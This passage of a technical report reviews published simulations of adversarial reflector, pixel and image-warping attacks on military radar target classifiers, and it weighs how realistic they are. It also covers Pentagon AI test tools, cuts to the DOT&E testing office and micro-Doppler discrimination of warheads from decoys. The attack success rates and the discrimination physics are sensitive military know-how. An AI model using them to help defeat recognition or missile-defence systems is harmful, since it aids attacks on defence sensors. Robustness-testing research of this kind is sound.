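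Many of the points the 2022 search found lay in the vehicle's shadow, where a reflector would barely show up because no beam reaches it. The shadow also moves when the radar does. Ye and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, therefore required every added point to lie on the vehicle, where it would also move with it. They tested nine networks on 100 MSTAR images, again with full knowledge of each network.

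Their method did significantly better than the 2022 one under this restriction, though they plotted the success rates without giving numbers. The comparison was unfair to the older method because they deleted any point that lay off the vehicle before scoring, which removed points that its attacks relied on. Restricting its search to the vehicle from the start would have been a fairer test.

Both simulations also simplify how echoes combine. Peng and colleagues justify adding the two images by noting that image formation is linear, which is true when an image records the phase of the echoes as well as their strength. The networks receive only strength, however, and the simulation appears to add strengths. If a pixel on the vehicle has a strength of 0.5 and the reflector contributes 0.3, the real result could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on whether the echoes cancel or reinforce each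 other, but the simulation always gives 0.8. At a wavelength of about 3 cm, moving the reflector 8 mm towards the radar is enough to change the real result from one extreme to the other.

Both locations are difficult for the attacker. On the vehicle, the outcome depends on differences of millimetres. The shadow has almost no other echo to interfere with, but no beam reaches it to be reflected.

### Training against added reflections

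The 2022 study also tested a defence that added reflections to the training images and taught the network, A-ConvNet, to classify the altered images correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy against pixel changes. This table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Training | Unaltered images | One added point | Three added points | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 39.6% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
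| Against added points | 97.4% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 13.4% |
| Against pixel changes | 96.5% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 86.5% |

Each kind of training helped against its own kind of attack but gave almost no protection against the other. Training on added points made the network much worse at handling pixel changes. A developer who reported only the 86.5% could make the classifier seem robust, although three reflections would still defeat it about nine times in ten.

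Training on added points reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the network still misclassified more than half of the images with three added points. The experiment used the same scattering model for training and the attack, so a real reflector that behaved differently might cause more errors.

### Attacking without the classifier or its data

An army that wants to hide its own tanks can measure them, build accurate computer models and simulate how they look to a radar, even though it doesn't have the enemy's classifier or radar images.

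In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how successful such an attacker would be. They used all 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images in SAMPLE, and trained eleven target networks on the measured images. The attacker trained a substitute network on the simulated images, calculated perturbations for those images, and applied them to the measured ones.

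| Attack | Substitute trained on measured images | Substitute trained on simulated images | Simulated images, improved substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (pixels) | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| Variant built to transfer (pixels) | 78.7% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Three added points | not reported | 26.3% | 35.3% |

The two pixel attacks succeeded about half as often when only simulated images were available. The researchers recovered much of this loss, without using any measured images, by adjusting the substitute so that its gradients varied more smoothly. Random noise of the same size caused errors on about 0.1% of images, so the perturbations clearly carried over something about the vehicles.

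The substitute didn't have to be a good classifier for the attack to succeed. Training it with added noise raised its accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91%, but lowered the attack's success rate from 25% to 18%. The substitute that produced the most successful attack was right only 47% of the time. A defender therefore can't assume that an enemy who is bad at recognising vehicles in radar images will also be bad at disguising them.

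The higher figures in the table are for pixel changes of up to 6% of the brightness range, which no enemy could make directly. The 35.3% figure for three added points is the most relevant to a physical attack, and it comes from 100 images and four target networks. Even in this test, the attacker in effect knew the viewing angle, because each simulated image matched a measured one taken from the same direction. Peng and colleagues argue that an enemy could work out the radar's frequency and viewing geometry from intelligence and received signals. That is plausible for a satellite, whose orbit is predictable, but less so for an aircraft, which can change course.

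The attack may be stronger than it looked in the test. Because the collection of measured images is small, the researchers attacked the same images that the target networks had trained on, and networks tend to be more confident about images they have already seen. The study did not test any defence.

### Negative robustness

A classifier can also seem robust to an attack because it relies on the background rather than the target. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this "negative robustness" in *SRAW-Attack*. If a network recognises a tank by the grass around it, altering the tank will not change the label.

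Suppose two networks each give an image a score of 4 for "tank", and the label changes if the score falls below 2. Network A gets 1 point from the vehicle and 3 from the ground. Network B gets 3.5 from the vehicle and 0.5 from the ground. An attacker alters the vehicle so that it contributes 60% less. Separately, someone parks the unaltered vehicle on new ground that contributes nothing.

| Network | Original score | Altered vehicle | New ground |
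|---|---|---|---|
| A, relies on the ground | 4 | 3.4 | 1 (wrong label) |
| B, relies on the vehicle | 4 | 1.9 (wrong label) | 3.5 |

A test that alters only the vehicle would rank network A as more robust, even though driving the tank to another field is enough to defeat the network. Training networks to ignore clutter, as a remedy for shortcuts, could have the opposite effect, as the researchers who tried it in 2023 feared.

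Zhang and colleagues built an attack to exploit this reliance on background. It warps the image smoothly and may stretch the background more than the vehicle. When the attacker had full knowledge of each network, the attack succeeded on an average of 78.6% of MSTAR images across eight networks, compared with 74.1% for the best rival method.

Three defences were tested on one network, ResNet. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 81.7% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 63.0%, but randomised smoothing (79.7%) and JPEG compression (78.6%) made little difference. The result for smoothing is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only limited changes in pixel values. Shifting a bright point by even one pixel can exceed that limit.

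The evidence that these networks have negative robustness is suggestive but limited. Zhang and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps that highlight the background, but they did not test whether the networks that resisted attack best also failed when vehicles were moved to new ground. Their results for one network, ConvNeXt, do fit the idea. Li and colleagues had found in 2023 that a ConvNeXt network depended more on clutter than any other they tested. In the 2026 experiment, projected gradient descent fooled ConvNeXt 60.3% of the time, less often than any other network. Warping fooled it 70.6% of the time. That rise of about ten points was the largest for any network, and the average was under six. But ConvNeXt is only one of eight networks, and the two teams trained their versions separately.

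In the 2022 experiments, the search for an added point fooled the networks on only 20.9% of images when it began in the background, compared with 45.6% when it began on the target or its shadow. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks depend heavily on the background. A likely explanation is that the useful information is spread over the whole background, as Shaya's experiments with blanked-out vehicles showed. One bright point leaves most of that information intact, while a warp disturbs all of it.

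A field cannot be stretched like a rubber sheet, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out their attack physically "remains challenging". They suggest that deceptive jamming, which feeds false echoes to the radar, might one day achieve something similar. For now, theirs is a digital attack that takes account of how networks process radar images.

### Four simulations and no field test

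All four teams started from real radar images but added the attack by computer. None built a reflector or jammer and observed it with a radar.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Images attacked | Success | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One to three added points | Network and viewing angle | 1,000 from MSTAR | 87.2% with three points, 25.7% on a different network | Training on added points |
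| Ye and colleagues, 2023 | One to three added points, on the vehicle only | Network and viewing angle | 100 from MSTAR | Plotted without figures | None |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Pixels, or three added points | Own vehicles, radar settings and viewing angle | 1,345 from SAMPLE (100 for added points) | 47.4% for pixels, 35.3% for added points | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | The geometry of the whole image | Network | A quarter of the MSTAR images used | 78.6% | Adversarial training, smoothing, compression |

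Later work has made the simulations more realistic. Lemeire and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the viewing angle and can point each reflector straight at the radar. They calculated the echo of a metal corner reflector from its shape and searched for a single arrangement that would work from many directions. Four reflectors fooled A-ConvNet on 69.1% of images. The attacker no longer needed to know the viewing angle, but still had full knowledge of the network and the radar's specifications.

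Their reflection model builds on an older one whose predictions closely match measurements of real reflectors. This supports the model for the echo of a reflector by itself, but not for a reflector on a steel vehicle, where waves bounce between the two. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, and that all evaluations in the field remain simulations.

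*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes an attack on the earlier step of finding objects in a scene. The attack weakens part of the radar image, an effect the researchers chose because it corresponds to something electronic jamming could do. Their claim of "strong potential for physical realization" is a judgement about feasibility, not a field measurement.

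A convincing field test would compare the same vehicle with reflectors in the calculated positions, with the same number placed at random, and with none. If random placement worked nearly as well, the calculation would add little, and an enemy could mount the attack without the classifier.

### Tyres on Russian aircraft

In the best-known field example, satellite photographs from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. This involved no calculation. Observers disagreed about the purpose. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft against drones, but that it was unclear whether they would work.

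In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tyres differently. According to the defence news site The War Zone, Moore said at a public discussion that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The site presented this as US confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse image-matching missiles. Such a missile compares the view from its camera with a stored picture of the target, much as early radar software compared vehicles with templates.

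The photographs are good evidence that the tyres were there. Moore's remark is evidence that somebody in the US military had seen or heard of recognition software failing on such aircraft. The report gave no error rates and did not identify the models. It also did not establish that any missile had missed because of tyres, or that image-matching missiles fail the same way as the models Moore had in mind.

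The explanation is still plausible. Tyres break up the outline of a wing, and they may change how it looks in infrared because rubber warms and cools differently from metal. An aircraft covered in tyres would be an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on bare aircraft. The advantage might not last, since the satellite images of the tyres are also new training examples.

### Calculated attacks or ordinary camouflage

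Calculated attacks are probably less practical than their headline figures suggest, because their success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. If a radar looks at a vehicle three times and the attack succeeds or fails independently each time, the chance of fooling the classifier on all three looks is about 66% at a success rate of 87% per look, but less than 2% at 26%. Real looks are not independent, but an enemy who must guess the network and the viewing angle can hardly rely on staying disguised.

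The studies also count any wrong label as a successful attack. MSTAR includes two types of tank and several armoured carriers, so labelling a T-72 as a T-62 counts as a success, even though the vehicle would probably still be a target. A bright reflector may also make the vehicle easier to find, which these tests don't measure because they start with an image already centred on the vehicle.

Classifiers are still not safe, because simpler methods may work just as well. Shaya's network mislabelled 77% of familiar vehicles in new scenes, without anyone trying to deceive it. That is three times the rate at which Peng and colleagues fooled a network by adding three points designed for a different one. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but an enemy can choose where to park without knowing anything about neural networks. Nets, tyres and corner reflectors are also cheap, and the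 reflectors can be placed at random. A calculated attack is difficult mainly because the attacker has to get the information it needs.

Public evidence of how ordinary camouflage affects learned classifiers in the field is also limited, consisting largely of remarks like Moore's. Still, the results together suggest that an enemy would try the simple methods first. If so, defenders would gain more from testing new backgrounds, coverings and attached objects than faint pixel patterns. They could still use calculated reflections to search for the worst case, because they know their own network.

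An enemy might find it worthwhile to calculate reflections that cause a particular wrong label, such as making a cheap decoy pass for a missile launcher. Ordinary decoys already do this by imitating the real object's shape and echo. None of the four studies designed its attack to cause a particular label, so they do not show whether a few calculated reflections could do it for less money. The 2022 study did record the wrong labels its three-point attack caused, and the networks mostly mistook each type of vehicle for the same two to five others.

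## Test tools and testing institutions, from 2022

To find such weaknesses before an enemy does, defenders need software to search for them and people to judge the results. Since 2022 the Pentagon has paid companies to turn research code for robustness tests, saliency maps and adversarial attacks into tools that ordinary test engineers can use. The tools examine one model at a time, mostly on camera images, so they can't show how a complete radar or missile system will perform. The office that oversees tests of complete systems lost two-thirds of its civilian positions in 2025 and had regained about a quarter of the lost positions by January 2026.

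### From research code to shared tools

In August 2022 the head of testing at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) presented a plan for a Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) describes the planned capability as a set of programs that work together and can test many kinds of model on many tasks. Some of the software already existed, including the XAITK toolkit and the Armory testbed from earlier DARPA programmes.

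Until then, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, military programmes often wrote their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together. Kitware, a US software company, develops two of the JATIC tools and had a $2.2 million contract for the second phase, so it has an interest in presenting the need as large. But CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* also reports a survey in which programmes consistently wanted shared test infrastructure.

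CDAO limited JATIC to testing models because the same tools can serve many missions, whereas later stages of testing require detailed knowledge of each system. JATIC first covered software that classifies images or finds objects in them. CDAO also wanted the tools to help testers without machine-learning expertise get 80 to 90% of the way to a solution.

### What each tool computes

| Tool | What the engineer supplies | What the tool computes |
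|---|---|---|
| DataEval | Training data and, for some checks, data from use | Correlations, duplicates, outliers, lowest possible error, changes in the data |
| NRTK | Test images and a condition such as haze | Copies of the images under that condition |
| XAITK | A model and images | Saliency maps |
| HEART | A model and images | Adversarial examples and the model's accuracy on them |
| MAITE | Models, data, alterations and metrics in a standard format | Scores for each combination |

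MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) is a set of common interfaces. If an organisation has ten models and five test tools, connecting every model directly to every tool takes 50 pieces of code, but writing one adapter for each model and each tool takes 15. Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* explains that NRTK can supply the altered images while MAITE runs the evaluation.

DataEval examines data, and OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes four functions. One looks for correlations that a model could learn as a shortcut. In MSTAR it could flag the link between vehicle and site, but presumably only if the records list the site. Another estimates the irreducible error, the share of cases that even the best classifier would get wrong. If two equally common vehicles produce identical range profiles in 10% of recordings, any classifier will misidentify about half of those, or 5% of all recordings.

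DataEval also removes duplicates and outliers, and it compares training data with data from operations. A statistical difference between the two doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a new radar band and a cluttered scene both changed the images, but the networks performed far better with the new band than with the cluttered scene.

NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, simulates sensors as well as weather. Some of its functions model the physics of a camera, including its optics and detector. Height affects the image because each pixel covers a patch of ground about *ph*/*f* wide, where *p* is the width of a pixel on the detector, *h* the camera's height and *f* the focal length. With 5-micrometre pixels and a focal length of 10 cm, each pixel covers 10 cm of ground from 2,000 metres, so a car 4.5 metres long spans 45 pixels. From 4,000 metres it spans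 about 22. An engineer can test a detection model on images simulated for both heights before anybody buys the camera.

XAITK makes saliency maps by masking and other methods. HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, extends IBM's library of attacks and defences. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM adapted the library to military uses such as drones and surveillance.

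MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed another tool in the collection, the rAI-toolbox. Two of its developers, Goodwin and Brown, had led the 2018 experiment on simulated radar signals. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, describe its central problem as finding

max *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*), over all permitted values of *δ*,

where *g* alters the input *x* and *δ* stands for the settings of the alteration. If *g* simply adds *δ* to the pixels, this is an ordinary adversarial attack. But *g* can be any alteration the software can calculate and follow gradients through. An engineer could write a *g* that adds the echo of a reflector, with *δ* as its position and strength. The toolbox can also search for one *δ* that does the most damage on average across many images, much as Lemeire and colleagues looked for one arrangement of reflectors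 that works from many directions.

A fault in such a tool can make a classifier look robust, because an attack that doesn't work properly causes few errors. Soklaski and colleagues therefore test their code against general rules. For example, the toolbox shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the size limit. If the limit is 1 and a perturbation has size 3, the code should divide it by 3, and running that step again should change nothing. Software checks these rules on many automatically generated inputs, so nobody has to know the correct answer in advance.

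Soklaski and colleagues demonstrated the toolbox on ordinary photographs. In one example, they used it to measure the accuracy of two networks under perturbations of five sizes from 0 to 2, which gave a curve for each network instead of a single score.

### A haze test from start to finish

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis work through a test of an object detector for a drone. They worry about fog and haze, which Kitware's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* rates as a high-severity risk. They start with one aerial photograph, in which the detector finds 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. NRTK then makes 30 versions of the photograph, raising the haze factor in equal steps from 0 to 2.7.

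The detector processes each version, and MAITE compares the results with those for the clear photograph. A new box matches an old one if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. If a box 20 pixels wide and 10 high shifts sideways by 5 pixels, the overlap is 150 pixels and the total area is 250, so the ratio is 0.6 and the boxes still match. A shift of 8 pixels reduces the ratio to 0.43, which is too low for a match.

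The score, called mean average precision, also accounts for missed objects, false detections and confidence. It is 1 if the results match those for the clear photograph, which the researchers confirmed with a haze factor of 0 before running the full test. Because the score is an average over the four classes, missing the only motorcycle can lower it by 0.25, while missing one of the 15 cars lowers it by only about 0.02.

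RichardWebster and Veenhuis report that the score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. They suggest writing in a test report that the detector handles light haze, that small and background objects already disappear at a factor of about 1.0, and that use above 1.5 would require haze countermeasures or further training.

Weather forecasts give visibility rather than a haze factor, so a drone operator needs a way to convert between them. In the standard model of haze, the contrast of an object at distance *d* falls to exp(−*βd*) of its original value, where *β* measures the haze's density. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is 3/*β*. If NRTK's factor corresponds to *βd*, visibility is 3*d* divided by the factor. The scores in this table assume an exactly straight line from 1 to 0.

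| Haze factor | Approximate score | Contrast left | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 61% | 6 times the distance to the object |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 37% | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 22% | 2 times |
| 2.5 | 0 | 8% | 1.2 times |

A limit of 1.5 would mean that a crew looking at vehicles 300 metres away should not rely on the detector when visibility is below 600 metres. But at that visibility the detector has already lost more than half of its score. A commander who needs a score of 0.8 should set the limit at 0.5, which corresponds to a visibility of 1,800 metres at the same distance. The right limit depends on how much harm an error would do, and RichardWebster and Veenhuis don't explain why they chose 1.5.

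Engineers can use saliency maps to examine errors before settling on a limit. Kitware's *Test and Analyze Model Robustness with NRTK and XAITK* combines the two toolkits to show how the features a detector relies on change as conditions get worse. Suppose the detector finds a car at a factor of 0.5 but misses it at 1.0. If the map at 0.5 highlights the car, the likely problem is low contrast, and training on hazy images may help. If it highlights the road beside the car, the detector may be relying on the road instead of the car, and training on hazy images of the same roads would not correct that.

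With 1,000 masked copies per map, making such maps for one photograph at all 30 haze levels takes 30,000 runs of the detector. At about 54 milliseconds per run on RichardWebster and Veenhuis's laptop, that would take 27 minutes, and a thousand photographs would take nearly 19 days. Engineers would therefore make maps only for a few errors near the proposed limit. They should also interpret the maps cautiously, since another guide, Kitware's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, calls the link between saliency maps and natural robustness "currently unclear".

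The haze test is a demonstration, and the paper recommends a more representative set of images for real use. The test also scores the detector's results in haze against its own results on the clear photograph. Missing a truck in both images therefore doesn't lower the score, and calling a truck a car in both counts as correct. A military test would need labels from people who know what is in the scene.

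RichardWebster and Veenhuis ran a second test with up to 275 simulated water drops on the lens. The score fell less smoothly because it depended on where the drops landed. They recommend repeating the test with several random arrangements. A limit based on a single arrangement could be too loose or too strict.

### Conditions the tools leave out

Kitware describes 20 operational risks and names a simulation in NRTK for eight of them. It names none for clouds, glare, shadows or a viewing angle that differs from the training data. The lack of a simulation for viewing angle is especially important because a new depression angle caused some of the largest accuracy losses in Liu and colleagues' radar tests. Engineers can blur or darken an existing photograph of a vehicle, but they can't turn it into a view of the vehicle's other side.

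Most of the available simulations would be of little use for testing radar. Fog hardly affects waves 3 cm long, and a radar has no lens on which drops can collect. A radar version of NRTK would need to simulate speckle, layover, changes in viewing angle and different types of ground, preferably in the received signal before the software forms an image. MAITE's interfaces should be easier to adapt, since they mostly specify how programs pass data to each other.

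An engineer also has to choose each perturbation in advance, as the MSTAR researchers chose their extended operating conditions. Testing conditions one at a time misses combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The demonstration's 30 haze levels and 15 water-drop counts make 450 combinations, and adding ten brightness levels makes 4,500. An attack that searches for the worst case needs fewer runs, but it searches only among the alterations the engineer has allowed.

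Simulated conditions can also differ from real ones, much as simulated signatures differ from measured ones. RichardWebster and Veenhuis call field data the gold standard and use simulation to complement it. An engineer could photograph the same scene on a few foggy days and check whether the detector's score falls as the simulation predicts. If it does, the simulated results for other haze levels become more credible.

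### Causes and coincidences in field data

The Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has developed the AI Robustness (AIR) tool for data that did not come from an experiment. The tool estimates how much a change of scenario affects an outcome and checks whether a classifier predicts the same effect. *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) illustrates this with drones that fly from two bases, Home and Away, to photograph certain places. A classifier predicts whether each mission will succeed, and its predictions suggest that the choice of base has little effect.

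That could be wrong if one base gets the harder missions. In this invented example, both bases succeed 70% of the time overall, but Home does better on easy and hard missions alike.

| Missions | From Home | From Away |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 succeed | 160 of 200 succeed |
| Hard | 120 of 200 succeed | 50 of 100 succeed |
| All | 210 of 300 succeed | 210 of 300 succeed |

The AIR tool works in three steps. It begins with causal discovery, in which software combines the data with a list of what can affect what. For instance, temperature can affect the build-up of ice, but ice can't affect temperature. The result is a diagram of causes. The next step, causal identification, uses the diagram to find variables that the analyst must hold constant to remove misleading correlations. Here that variable is difficulty, *z*. The last step estimates the average causal effect:

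Σ *P*(*z*) [*P*(success | Home, *z*) − *P*(success | Away, *z*)].

Half of the missions are easy and half are hard, so the effect is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.10. Flying from Home raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, although the overall rates are equal.

AIR puts a confidence interval around this estimate and checks whether the classifier's predicted effect lies inside it. With these numbers, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so the tool would flag a classifier that predicts no effect. AIR makes two such estimates, each holding a different set of variables constant. Testa advises users to suspect significant bias if the classifier falls outside both intervals, and to check some of the data if it falls outside one. In Testa's drone example, the classifier fell outside both, and the tool identified the sensitivity of the region and the urgency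 of the mission as the variables to examine before retraining.

AIR could help with a target classifier after deployment. If most images of launchers came from winter flights and most images of trucks from summer ones, AIR might separate the effect of the season from that of the vehicle. But Testa's example uses a table of variables, not images, and AIR can adjust only for recorded variables. It also relies on a correct causal diagram. A developer who can randomise test conditions, as in the haze example, doesn't need this adjustment.

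A pass from AIR is also weak evidence when data are scarce. With a quarter as many missions in each group, the interval in the example would widen to about −4 to 24 points, so a classifier that predicts no effect would pass. Even with plenty of data, a classifier can predict the right average effect while getting many individual cases wrong. Testa describes the tool as a work in progress.

### From models to whole systems

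CDAO's test guidance distinguishes four kinds of test and has a framework for each. Model tests, the only kind JATIC covers, examine the classifier and its data. Systems integration tests check whether the classifier works reliably and securely inside the larger system. Human systems integration tests examine whether people can understand the output, make good decisions and carry out their missions. Operational tests use representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic opponents.

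The loss of the Tornado in 2003 shows why testing software alone is not enough. Such testing could have exposed the overly broad criteria in Patriot's classification software, but only a test of the whole system might have shown that the crew had no good way to question a wrong label.

A model that scores well in tests can also perform worse in use for purely technical reasons. Engineers usually test a radar classifier on images with a vehicle in the middle, but in use it receives whatever the earlier detection steps pass on. The vehicle may be off-centre, or missing because the detector overlooked it. The detector and classifier may also make errors in the same conditions, since fog that hides a vehicle from the detector can confuse the classifier too.

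CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* gives organisations questions for self-assessment but sets no pass marks. Organisations check whether their metrics suit the task and the operational context, and whether they test both the components and the integrated system. They also check whether they monitor performance continuously, use the results to improve the model, and have clear criteria for retiring it. CDAO's experience with earlier programmes suggests why fixed marks would be difficult. CDAO warns testers that their starting metrics will not be the correct ones, and tells them to save data for later tests because they will almost certainly split the data wrongly at first.

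Elliott acknowledged in 2022 that testers can examine only a fraction of the situations an AI system may face, and that it is hard to generalise from the results. The operational framework therefore called for smaller, more frequent tests against a variety of threats, and for systems that fail "gracefully", without catastrophe. A target classifier could do this by returning "unknown" and leaving the decision to an operator, but only if the operator has time to make it.

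DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group of specialists who play the enemy, to attack whole AI-enabled battlefield systems. HEART can measure how often an altered image fools a classifier, but an attack on a whole system also tests whether the error persists over further looks and whether other sensors or a suspicious operator catch it. The defender could do better or worse than in the classifier test. A bright reflector that fools the classifier may also draw the operator's attention to the vehicle, and an attacker who jams the data link may not need to fool the classifier at all.

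Simulation will have to supply part of the evidence, because nobody can stage every kind of battle. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) calls for testers to compare simulations rigorously with physical tests, and for investment in facilities that can imitate threats that use AI and electronic warfare. The office also promises to overhaul test policy and manuals. These plans require specialists, but the office has lost many of its own.

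### Fewer people to oversee the tests

DOT&E has overseen and guided operational tests of US weapons for more than four decades. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut functions that the law does not require. The memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), called such functions redundant and non-essential, and reduced the civilian staff to 30 positions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

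| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in the four years before. Staff cuts may be one reason, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, according to GAO, some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

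The number of programmes per position gives a rough idea of the workload. It was about three before the cuts, nearly six in June 2025 if the list had already shrunk to 173 programmes, and just under four with the January 2026 positions. If all 265 programmes had stayed on the list, the January figure would have been almost six. These ratios include administrative staff but not military staff, so they are useful only for comparison.

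Headcount alone understates the problem if the remaining staff have the wrong expertise. Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Military Times reports that the officers named electronic warfare as a specific gap. This matters for radar classifiers because evaluators must understand jamming to judge whether a test simulated it realistically.

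GAO's warning relies largely on what the officers said, and they have an interest in keeping their office well staffed. But the staffing figures and the interruption in access to data support their account. The Pentagon argued that the old structure wasted resources and slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but also that staff had taken on more work than they could handle.

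The officers also worried that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by buying weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee programmes that use this route, along with classified ones, in some form. It also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

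In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that testers help plan purchases and test repeatedly as a design develops. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated testing would suit learned classifiers, which developers may retrain often, but each new version gives test staff more to review. In June 2026, DOT&E was still analysing whether it had enough people for its work.

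## Learned classification in missile defence, 2018 to 2026

DOT&E also oversees tests of the US missile defence, whose early warning radars are receiving software that uses machine learning to classify objects in midcourse. The government publishes no accuracy figures for this software, and academic studies of similar classifiers rely mainly on simulated objects. Flight tests have shown that the defence as a whole can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The Pentagon now wants a larger and more automated defence, but there is much less public evidence that this would work.

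### Classifying objects by length and wobble

The choice of radar data depends on the phase of flight. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* reports that software can estimate a missile's total length from range profiles while the rocket engines are burning. In midcourse, engineers use range profiles and images from inverse synthetic aperture radar, which uses the object's rotation instead of the radar's movement.

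Wei and colleagues simulated range profiles from 64 frequencies spaced 15.625 MHz apart. The resulting bandwidth of 1 GHz is enough to separate echoes 15 cm apart. If a cone 1.5 metres long points 60° away from the radar's line of sight, its apparent length along that line is 1.5 × cos 60° = 0.75 metres, or five steps of the profile. If the cone wobbles by 10° either way, its apparent length varies between about 0.5 and 1 metre. One profile therefore reveals little about the true length, but a series of them shows how much and how quickly the apparent length varies.

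Wei and colleagues reduced each series to a list of features before classifying it. A convolutional network can instead take the whole series as an image, with distance on one axis and time on the other, and learn to detect patterns such as a peak that moves back and forth.

The wobble also shifts the frequency of the echo. A point that moves towards the radar at speed *v* raises the frequency by 2*v*/*λ*, where *λ* is the wavelength. Suppose the tip of a cone is a distance *ℓ* from its centre of mass, and its axis circles the direction of travel at an angle *θ*, turning at *ω* radians per second. The shift then swings between plus and minus

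(2/*λ*) *ωℓ* sin *θ* cos *β*,

where *β* is zero when the radar looks from the side and 90° when it looks from straight ahead. With a wavelength of 3 cm, a distance of 1 metre, three turns per second and an angle of 10°, the largest shift is 218 Hz from the side. An object of the same size that tumbles end over end can reach 1,257 Hz, so the two are easy to tell apart. A decoy that wobbles by 10° produces the same 218 Hz as the warhead. Seen from almost straight ahead, with *β* at 85°, the warhead's shift drops to 19 Hz.

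*Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* describes how a network can use these shifts. Software cuts the echo into short, overlapping pieces and calculates the frequencies in each to produce a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time. It then analyses each row of the spectrogram for repeating patterns to produce a cadence velocity diagram, which shows how often each shift recurs. An object that turns three times a second produces a peak at 3 Hz, while noise that does not repeat only blurs the diagram. One copy of ResNet-18 extracts features from the spectrogram and another from the diagram, and a final layer uses both sets of features to choose a label.

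The simulated radar watched each object for one, two or four seconds. The slowest objects turned once every four seconds, so a one-second recording covered only a quarter of a turn. A radar watching ten objects one after another would need 40 seconds to record each for four seconds.

### Tests on six simulated shapes

The researchers simulated three kinds of cone and three pieces of debris: a cylinder, a curved plate and a square plate. Many earlier simulations had treated each reflecting point as either on or off, because realistic echo strengths require a measurement or a detailed calculation. This simulation traced radar waves as they bounced off each shape, so it also reproduced the strength of the echo, which makes the effect of noise more realistic. The researchers still assumed how the objects moved, with all the cones wobbling by 4° to 12° and all the debris tumbling.

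Adding the second picture raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.39% compared with networks that received only one, which is at most about four more correct labels per thousand images. In two other simulated studies, the 2018 Lincoln Laboratory experiment and Wang and colleagues' infrared study, accuracy was 86 to 90% on unaltered inputs, which gives a rough idea of overall accuracy on such tasks. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, and none of these figures measures accuracy on real warheads.

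The micro-Doppler study did include noise, with signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 20 decibels in steps of five. At −10 decibels, the noise is ten times as powerful as the signal. But the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to the training set, so the test probably has the same weakness as the random split of ATRNet-STAR. If each simulated motion appears at all seven noise levels, nearly every test image matches a training image except for its noise.

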